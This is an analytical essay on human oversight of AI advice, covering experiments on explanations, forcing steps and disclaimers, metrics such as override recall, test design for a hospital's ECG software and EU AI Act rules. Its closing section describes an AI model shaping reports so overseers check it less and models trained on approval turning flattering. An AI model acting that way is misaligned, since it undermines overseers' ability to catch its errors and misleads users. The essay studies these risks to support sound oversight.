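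Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but the design isn't practical, because software that can detect where its path crosses a wall should look for another exit instead of suggesting that path.

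The ordinary highlights also had an advantage over most real explanations, because the experimenters made sure every error was visible in the explanation. In Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the error was often a missing step, and people noticed fewer than half of the missing steps.

### Which explanations people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalize the point about mazes. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. For many problems, finding a solution is slow but checking a proposed one is fast. An AI can help a lot with such problems, even if it is often wrong, because the person can quickly reject its mistakes.

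An explanation's format matters less than whether the person can use it to check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. Highlighted praise in a review doesn't allow the same check, as Bansal and colleagues' example showed.

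Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written rationales. Fok and Weld count the rationales as verifiable in the experiment that succeeded, where the rationales were interactive, but not in the one that failed. Interactivity may well have made the difference, but the theory would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations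 before the results were known.

The theory also comes close to saying that explanations help when they are helpful. Fok and Weld acknowledge that it may appear self-evident, but it does make predictions. In an example they did not test, a reader must decide which of three exits has the shortest route. Fok and Weld predict that highlighting a route to the recommended exit will not help, because she can't tell from it whether another exit is closer. Showing the shortest route to each exit should help, because she can compare them.

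Even a good explanation may let a person confirm a correct answer but not rule out a wrong one. In a maze, a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is correct, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, because another path might reach it. An overseer who finds a flaw in an explanation therefore still has to work out the answer herself.

Checking the AI's answers also improves accuracy only slightly if the AI is rarely right. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly and can always tell whether the AI is right. With help from an AI that is right 10% of the time, her accuracy rises only to 82%.

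Many tasks that people want AI to help with allow even less verification. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't verify it, because nobody knows yet. A doctor reading an ECG can partly check the software's diagnosis. If the software marks the uneven gaps between heartbeats that suggest atrial fibrillation, she can measure them on the tracing, though other conditions can also make a heartbeat uneven.

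### Evidence without a verdict

An interface can also make checking easier by finding the evidence and leaving the verdict to the overseer. Jain and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind with raters who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

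The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average rater working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, less often than the raters. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance on these sentences, with about 72 raters for each.

Only one form of assistance significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters with no help. Search results without the quotations made no difference, and neither did a pair of opposing AI arguments.

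The quotations helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. On sentences it judged correctly, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, which is no significant difference. These figures imply that d' rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, so the raters' own verdicts became better at separating the fact-checker's right verdicts from its wrong ones. (The published figures for unaided raters don't quite fit together. The two halves imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%, which would make the gain larger.)

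Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, with 86% accuracy, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Both versions showed the same quotations, so the harm must have come from the reasoning and the verdict.

The improvement from quotations alone is less certain than it looks. Its p-value was 0.023, and with nine forms of assistance, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them worked. In a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped. The version with the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made raters significantly less accurate overall.

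Practice may also explain about half of the two-point gain in Jain and colleagues' main result. They used the fact-checker's verdict on sentences where it was confident and a majority vote of raters on the rest. This method was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotations. But the raters who saw quotations worked later, and many had probably done the task before. When practised raters voted without help, the figure was 90.3%.

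### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing adds a step that is supposed to make people think, rather than making checking easier. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think*. People had to wait before seeing the AI's suggestion, choose whether to see it, or record their own answer first.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, these interface changes made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. This looks more like greater caution about all advice than a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

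Recording an answer before seeing the AI's has become the most popular of these steps, and it had some early support. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, people who answered first performed better than people who immediately saw the AI's answer and an explanation. Two trials from 2026 were less encouraging.

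In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

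The AI's accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. In the last block, the experimenters also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of recommendations that physicians rejected. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation rejected 52%, and those who saw it first rejected 65%. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 14 points on this 13-point difference, so answering first may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

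Physicians who answered first classified the sounds on their own about as accurately in the last block as in the first, but they became less confident in their initial answers and often changed right answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

The physicians' deference was more reasonable than it looks, because the experimenters had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When she and an AI with 96% accuracy disagree about a yes-or-no question, the AI will be right eight times in nine. The physicians' mistake was failing to notice that the 96% figure no longer applied, and recording their own answers first gave them no direct evidence of that.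 A hospital that kept everyone's first answers could have seen their agreement with the AI fall sharply, even though most of the physicians didn't notice.

The experiment does not show how physicians would respond to a more realistic malfunction. Few medical systems fall from 90% to zero in 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The physicians also had no access to the patient or to other test results, which might have settled a disagreement.

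Spillner and colleagues found a clearer harm. Their 300 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of them. Participants who answered first were significantly more likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. The effect was large enough to raise someone's chance of accepting a wrong answer from 50% to about 61%.

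Overall agreement with the AI rose much less, which implies that agreement with its right answers hardly changed. Answering first therefore seems to have made these participants worse at telling good advice from bad. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. But everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the result might not hold for other errors. Participants also received a flat fee whether or not they were right.

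People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still accept that advice when it's good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of ears, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Every clinician answered first, so these results can't show whether the order mattered, but they show how often an override can be a mistake when the AI is accurate.

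The theory about the effort of checking may explain these mixed results. Someone who has recorded her own answer knows when the AI disagrees with her, but she has no new evidence about which of them is right, and finding out takes as much work as before.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the display according to how much each person trusted the AI at the time, whereas most interfaces show everyone the same thing. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

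Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to raise people's trust when it was low and lower it when it was high. If trust was below 5, the display added reasons why the AI's answer might be right. If trust was above 8, the display added reasons why the answer might be wrong, much like the second half of a two-sided explanation.

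The results were judged by inappropriate reliance, which is the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected. This sum falls only if people improve more on one kind of advice than they worsen on the other.

Supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and explanations of why the AI might be wrong reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The often-quoted 38% is the best result from several settings and applies only when people had low trust and the AI disagreed with their first answer. Accuracy rose by 10% to 19% in the low-trust cases.

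The timing of the explanations seems to have mattered. Doctors who saw supporting explanations for every case became less accurate than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations exposed people to many misleading ones.

Pauses also helped when trust was high. People who had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision on a science question relied on the AI less when it was wrong and were more accurate. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. (It was in fact doing no extra reasoning.)

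There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these improvements. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, and the comparisons include only decisions made when trust was low or high. An explanation that works may change a person's trust, and therefore which of her later decisions are included, so the groups may differ in more than the display.

An interface that used this method would also need a measure of its user's trust. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which a doctor reading a hundred tracings is unlikely to do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not accurately predict when it was low or high. Participants' trust could also respond to the AI's mistakes because they learned the right answer each time, which most overseers do not.

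### Disclaimers, highlighted words and hidden answers

A warning is the easiest remedy to add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared a warning with two more elaborate interface changes. Their 400 participants answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The experimenters made good and bad advice about equally common.

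One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it. A third saw highlights on the words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group got advice without the final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The values of d' and c follow from the two acceptance rates.

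| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

All three changes reduced overreliance, but highlighting did so mainly by making people reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their d' hardly changed. This may be because a low probability often means only that the model could have used a different word. For example, a highlighted "however" doesn't tell the reader whether the argument is sound.

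Leaving out the answer also made people less willing to follow advice, as the estimation task shows more clearly. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed good advice 91% of the time when it included the answer and 67% when it didn't. For bad advice, the figures were 85% and 57%. In both cases d' is about 0.3, so the whole difference comes from people's threshold for following advice. Many people may have decided that it wasn't worth doing the arithmetic to get the answer.

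The disclaimer is the only change that Bo and colleagues credit with better-placed reliance, and only on the logic questions. Even that effect is surprising, because the wording was the same for right and wrong advice. Like the randomly placed expressions of doubt in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer could help only by making people recheck the advice, which is much easier for a logic question than for the number of beans in a photograph.

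This result is fragile, however. d' rose by 0.44, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6. Bo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for their own measure, but their tests appear to be one-sided, since no p-value in their results exceeds 0.5. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes, and their participants saw it only a few times.

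The changes did little to make participants' confidence more accurate. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. The disclaimer was a partial exception, since those who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

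The highlighted paths in large mazes and the quotations for fact-checkers improved discrimination, and both gave people something they could check themselves. The fact-checkers' gain disappeared with practice. Explanations and pauses matched to a person's trust also seem to have improved discrimination, at least for people who learned the right answer after every problem. A disclaimer may have improved it on two logic questions.

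Highlighting uncertain words, leaving out the answer, and adding the forcing steps that Buçinca and colleagues tested mostly made people more suspicious, so they rejected good advice along with bad. In the two trials from 2026, people who recorded an answer first were no more suspicious of wrong advice, and in the larger trial they accepted more of it.

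## How to test an oversight interface by the interventions it produces

The same kind of display often helped on one task and did nothing on another, so a hospital choosing a display for its ECG software can't rely on other people's experiments and has to test the display with its own doctors and tracings. The easiest tests, asking the doctors what they think of the display or counting how often they agree with the software, don't show whether they catch its errors.

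### What users report and what they ask for

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR in *Usable Is Not Enough*. The tool uses language models to help write systematic literature reviews, which summarise the research on a question using a documented method. Users must approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but a single confirmation is enough for each. The 63 participants, mostly researchers and students, tried the tool for about 15 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

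They rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average. Their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" averaged lower, at 3.02, but 22 of them (35%) rated their trust 4 or 5. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust its unchecked output more, with a correlation of 0.30.

Islam and colleagues conclude that good usability and compulsory checkpoints do not ensure oversight. This is a fair warning, but their study doesn't show that anyone failed to check. They did not record checking, and participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the compulsory steps. The study also did not measure the reports' accuracy, so nobody can tell whether a trust rating of 4 was too high.

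Questionnaires are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Designers can also ask overseers what they want. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. The participants then designed their ideal interface on paper.

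Some of the groups' ideas would probably help. All four wanted to sort or filter the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. Two left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer to avoid grading everything again.

Participants also asked for displays that have often failed to improve discrimination, including explanations and human-like cues. One group added a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, and another added a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer was on the screen. If the AI decided which answers were good, the penguin would only repeat the AI's verdict. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. They also argue that overseers need to find the work meaningful to keep doing it well, which is a good reason to listen to such requests. But the designs still need testing, because the workshops did not measure whether they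 helped anyone catch errors.

Overall accuracy does measure behaviour, but it can hide what happens when the system is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the score combined cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors, and a tester who looked only at the combined score would have missed this.

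### What to count instead

Three simple ratios describe an overseer's interventions:

Override recall = wrong outputs overridden / all wrong outputs

Override precision = wrong outputs overridden / all overrides

Correction rate = wrong outputs replaced by a better answer / wrong outputs overridden

Recall is not enough by itself, because a doctor who rejected every diagnosis would have a recall of 100%. The table applies recall and precision to the two imaginary ECG displays from earlier, assuming the software misreads ten tracings in a hundred.

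| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses rejected, out of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Right diagnoses rejected, out of 90 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Override recall | 50% | 20% |
| Override precision | 22% | 31% |

Display A has better recall and display B has better precision, as expected when the doctor's d' is nearly the same on both and only her threshold differs.

Precision also depends on how often the software is wrong. If half of the diagnoses in a test were wrong and the doctor behaved the same way with display A, her precision would be 71%. Experimenters should therefore report the share of correct outputs that people overrode, so others can calculate precision at the error rate they expect.

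The correction rate matters because catching an error doesn't always fix it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance programme, separates how well the AI flags errors from how well reviewers correct them. When reviewers combined AI flags with ordinary review, failed corrections were a bigger threat than missed flags, because unflagged cases could still go to ordinary review but flagged cases weren't reviewed again.

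When a person oversees an agent, how quickly they intervene can matter as much as recall. The average time to intervene is misleading if it includes only the errors that people caught. If they miss all the difficult errors, the display will look fast because the average covers only the easy ones. It is better to set a deadline, such as the moment before the agent overwrites the biologist's data, and measure the share of errors that she stops by then.

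All of this can be combined into a net value, measured against accepting everything the system produces:

Net value = harm avoided − cost of wrong overrides − cost of review time

Suppose a needless rejection costs ten minutes of a colleague's time, and the doctor finds the right diagnosis for 80% of the errors she catches. Reviewing a hundred tracings takes her 100 minutes with display A and 50 minutes with display B. If an uncorrected error is as bad as losing h minutes of work, the net values are

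Display A: 4h − 180 − 100

Display B: 1.6h − 45 − 50

If preventing one needless anticoagulant prescription is worth less than about 59 minutes of work, neither display makes the review worthwhile. Display B is better between about 59 and 77 minutes, and display A is better above that. Putting a patient on anticoagulants for no reason is surely worse than losing 77 minutes of work, so the hospital should choose display A, despite its lower precision, lower overall accuracy and longer review time.

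A test must also measure the harm done by wrong overrides, because it varies a lot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts the risks that human intervention introduces alongside those of the AI. The risks from intervention are small in some settings. *ReplayRCA* (2026) had AI supervisors watch other AI agents, then replayed the agents' runs to estimate how much damage the supervisors had prevented. One supervisor interrupted 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded, but this did almost no damage, because interrupting such runs changed their results by less than a point on average. The best supervisor prevented a net 29.1 points of damage. This score doesn't count the time a user would lose if an agent kept stopping for no reason.

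Net value also depends heavily on the system's error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used language models as overseers. Giving them a detailed trace reduced the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms from 39% to 60% of the correct items. When half of the items are wrong, the trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one item in ten were wrong and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to do at least 135 times as much harm.

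### Who changed their mind

Override recall doesn't show whether the doctor would have made the same mistake without the software. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's. They then count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

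Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never changed her mind would get the reverse scores.

Schemmer and colleagues used these rates in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that influenced it.

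| | Verdict only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% self-reliance rate as a sign that people without highlights were good at recognising wrong advice. This seems mistaken, because the same people rejected 70% of the right advice. They mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI advised, and the two rates give a d' of only 0.04.

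With highlights, d' was about 0.23. People followed more of the right advice (p = 0.05) but not significantly more of the wrong advice, so Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people more willing to follow the AI. The two rates support this only weakly because, judging from the published tests, the gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice grew by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12.

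The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. Advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points without highlights and raised it by 2.5 points with them, a statistically significant difference. Half of the advice was wrong, so simply following more of it would not have had this effect. But about two fifths of the difference arose because the group with highlights happened to start with lower accuracy. Trust hardly differed between the groups, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have shown no effect.

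Interpreting a display's effect requires both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than highlighted features did, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. An experimenter who reported only one rate could have presented the examples as a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the rate.

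The method has two drawbacks for testing oversight. Recording an answer first can change what people do next, as it seems to have done in Spillner and colleagues' trial. The rates also leave out cases where the doctor at first makes the same mistake as the software. If she later notices the mistake, the patient benefits but neither rate changes. Override recall should therefore be the main result, and the two rates can help explain it.

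### How much a better display could gain

The hospital also needs to know whether its doctors lose more by following the software too often or by following it on the wrong tracings. The method that Guo and colleagues applied to the law-school questions separates these losses. The benchmark is the score of their ideal decision-maker, and the restricted benchmark is the score when that decision-maker must choose the AI's answer as often as the real person did. The baseline is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Then

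Reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the doctor and the software each decide whether a hundred tracings show atrial fibrillation. Both are right on 78 and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 19, with the software right on 12 and the doctor on 7. The software alone scores 90, which is the baseline. A decision-maker who always knew which one to believe would score 97.

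In practice the doctor sides with the software on 14 of the 19, and it is right on 10 of those. She keeps her own answer on the other five and is right on three, so her score is 91. If she had still sided with the software 14 times but chosen the best cases for it, she would have scored 95. Her reliance loss is therefore 2/7 and her discrimination loss is 4/7. Telling her that she follows the software slightly too often could gain her at most two correct diagnoses. She would gain the other four only if something helped her see which tracings the software had misread.

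The example assumes that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. Some tracings are too ambiguous for that, so the calculated discrimination loss is larger than any display could remove. Guo and colleagues' more cautious version groups similar cases and checks the resulting decisions on data left out of the calculation. The scores can also measure harm instead of accuracy, so that a missed arrhythmia counts more than a needless second opinion.

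A hospital could estimate the baseline and benchmark in a pilot study before it builds a display. If they are nearly the same, as in the hotel-review experiment where the AI was far better than people, no display can make a person and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

### Running the test

The hospital can measure override recall only on diagnoses it knows are wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting known errors among verified cases when natural errors are too rare. Nuclear operators face simulated emergencies for the same reason when they requalify, and software testers plant faults in code. The paper also advises organisations to specify in advance which kinds of error they are testing for and when reviewers must detect them.

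The most realistic seeded errors are the software's own past mistakes, shown with whatever explanation or confidence score it produced at the time. If a tester instead changes a correct diagnosis and leaves the explanation unchanged, the mismatch may reveal the error. But the hospital knows only about the past mistakes that somebody caught, which are probably easier to spot than the rest. A panel of cardiologists could re-read a random sample of old tracings to find mistakes that everyone missed.

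The hospital then assigns doctors at random to three groups. One sees only the software's diagnosis, and another sees the diagnosis with the new display. The third sees a display that looks like the new one but contains no information about the tracing, such as highlights in random places. (The test should use archived tracings, so that no patient's treatment depends on random highlights.)

The third group is useful because even a display that carries no information can affect people's decisions. Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, included random highlights. People who saw these highlights with the AI's verdicts accepted the verdicts more often, and were more accurate, than people who saw the verdicts alone. The AI was so accurate that agreeing with it more often was enough to raise their accuracy. Without such a control, a tester could easily attribute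 an effect of a display's appearance to the information in it.

The participants should be the people who will do the job, with the training they will have. Faas and colleagues' workshops suggest that this training has to cover oversight, because even experienced graders went back to grading when they were supposed to oversee. Professionals may also catch errors that members of the public would miss. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline whose software had shown staff some miscalculated risk scores. The staff were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, and they used other information to do so. A test that hid this information would have underestimated their recall.

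Finally, the test should last for weeks. People may pay extra attention to a new display at first, then learn to ignore it or use it better. The quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers made no difference once the raters had more practice. It also helps to switch the display off at the end to see how the doctors manage without it. In a worked example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity*, an organisation detects 91% of errors with an automated checker and 50% without it. These figures come from a model, but they show how good results with a tool can hide weak skills.

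### How many errors are enough

Suppose doctors override 40% of wrong diagnoses with the current display, and the hospital wants to know if a new one raises this to 55%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong outputs needed in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.55, and p is their average, 0.475. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The hospital would need about 173 wrong outputs per group. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, it would need about 1,530 per group.

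Many of the experiments so far were much smaller. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared two agent interfaces, with 24 judgments of wrong answers per interface. By this formula, that is enough to reliably detect a rise from 40% to nearly 80%, but not a much smaller one.

The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. Judgments by the same doctor are not, because some doctors are more careful or more skilled than others. If each doctor sees m wrong outputs, and the correlation between judgments by the same doctor is ρ, then n must be multiplied by

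1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten wrong outputs per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the 173 rises to 329, which requires 33 doctors per group. Showing each doctor 50 errors would still require 21 doctors per group, and no number of errors would reduce this below 17. The errors should also vary between doctors, because if everyone sees the same ten, the test mostly measures how people respond to those ten.

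### Rare errors and announced tests

If the software is wrong one time in ten, each group has to review about 3,300 tracings to see 329 wrong outputs. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, each group has to review almost 33,000. The hospital will be tempted to plant more errors to save time.

But because of the prevalence effect, a test with many errors will probably overstate recall. It may also overstate false alarms, since the students in Epping and colleagues' study raised more of them as cancerous cells became more common. Training may not solve the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that newly trained airport screeners also miss rare targets. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test at a convenient error rate and a smaller part at the real one, to see how far recall drops. If rarity mainly changes people's threshold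 for flagging an error, d' should carry over to ordinary work better than recall does.

Doctors who know a test is under way will probably check more carefully than usual. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment may have improved between rounds partly because they realised it contained traps. But keeping a test completely secret is hard to justify, since staff have an interest in knowing when their employer is measuring them.

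The hospital could tell doctors that seeded errors will appear in the coming year, without saying when. If these appear during live work, the system must reveal and remove each one as soon as the doctor has decided, before it can affect a patient. Later audits can show whether doctors catch natural errors as often as seeded ones. If they catch natural errors much less often, they may have learned to recognise the seeded ones. Regular seeding might also keep doctors alert by making errors less rare, but then the measured recall would apply only while the seeding continued.

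### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely.

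These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

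Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it neither requires providers to measure override recall nor sets a minimum for it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets effective oversight as requiring a real capacity to monitor and intervene. On this reading, a person who approves every decision without judging it is not an overseer. But the paper acknowledges that thresholds for effectiveness are hard to set when nobody can define "safe enough".

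*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, covering items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. A checklist takes little work, but an interface could pass it without helping anyone catch an error. Langer and colleagues warn that tests need a lot of expertise and may not carry over from one setting to another. They suggest combining the two by testing when the checklist gives no clear result.

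Cost is a serious objection to testing for small companies, but it need not be prohibitive. The hospital's test would take about 165 hours of doctors' time if 99 doctors, in three groups of 33, each read 100 tracings at a minute per tracing. Preparing the errors and analysing the results would take additional work. The maker of the ECG software could run the test once and share the results with every hospital that buys the product, though hospitals with very different staff or patients might need to repeat it. Regulators could also ask providers to publish override recall and the share of right outputs overridden, with and without the display, even before anyone agrees on a threshold.

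## How an AI system could come to shape what its overseer sees

A test like the hospital's covers only the version of the interface that was tested. Vendors revise their displays and developers retrain the models behind them, so operators may now be more likely to accept the output of an interface that passed last year.

An AI system could come to shape what its overseer sees in four ways. Designers may keep the displays that users like. Developers may train a model on people's approval, which rewards it for being convincing. A model may write the summaries that people use to judge its work. Or a model may deliberately shape its reports so that people check it less. Only deliberate shaping requires the model to have an aim regarding its overseer, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

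### Choosing displays by preference

People do not always prefer the displays that help them find errors, as Lim and colleagues found with plans. Preferences can also be very lopsided. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, who turned two standard kinds of AI explanation into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases for one kind and 90% for the other. A company that chose its explanations by asking users would therefore choose the narratives.

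That choice might do no harm. Narratives also tended to help people understand how the AI had reasoned, and they did not change how often people agreed with it.

Choosing a display by users' behaviour can be worse than choosing it by their opinions. A vendor that treats overrides as a sign of dissatisfaction would keep display B of the two imaginary ECG displays, because the doctor overrides much less with it, even though the doctor also catches fewer errors. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting less oversight. None of the studies described here followed a real product through several versions, so it is unclear how often companies choose displays this way.

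### Training on approval

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters approve of some wrong answers, training rewards those answers too.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training models on these preferences sometimes made them sacrifice truth for agreement. The paper also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

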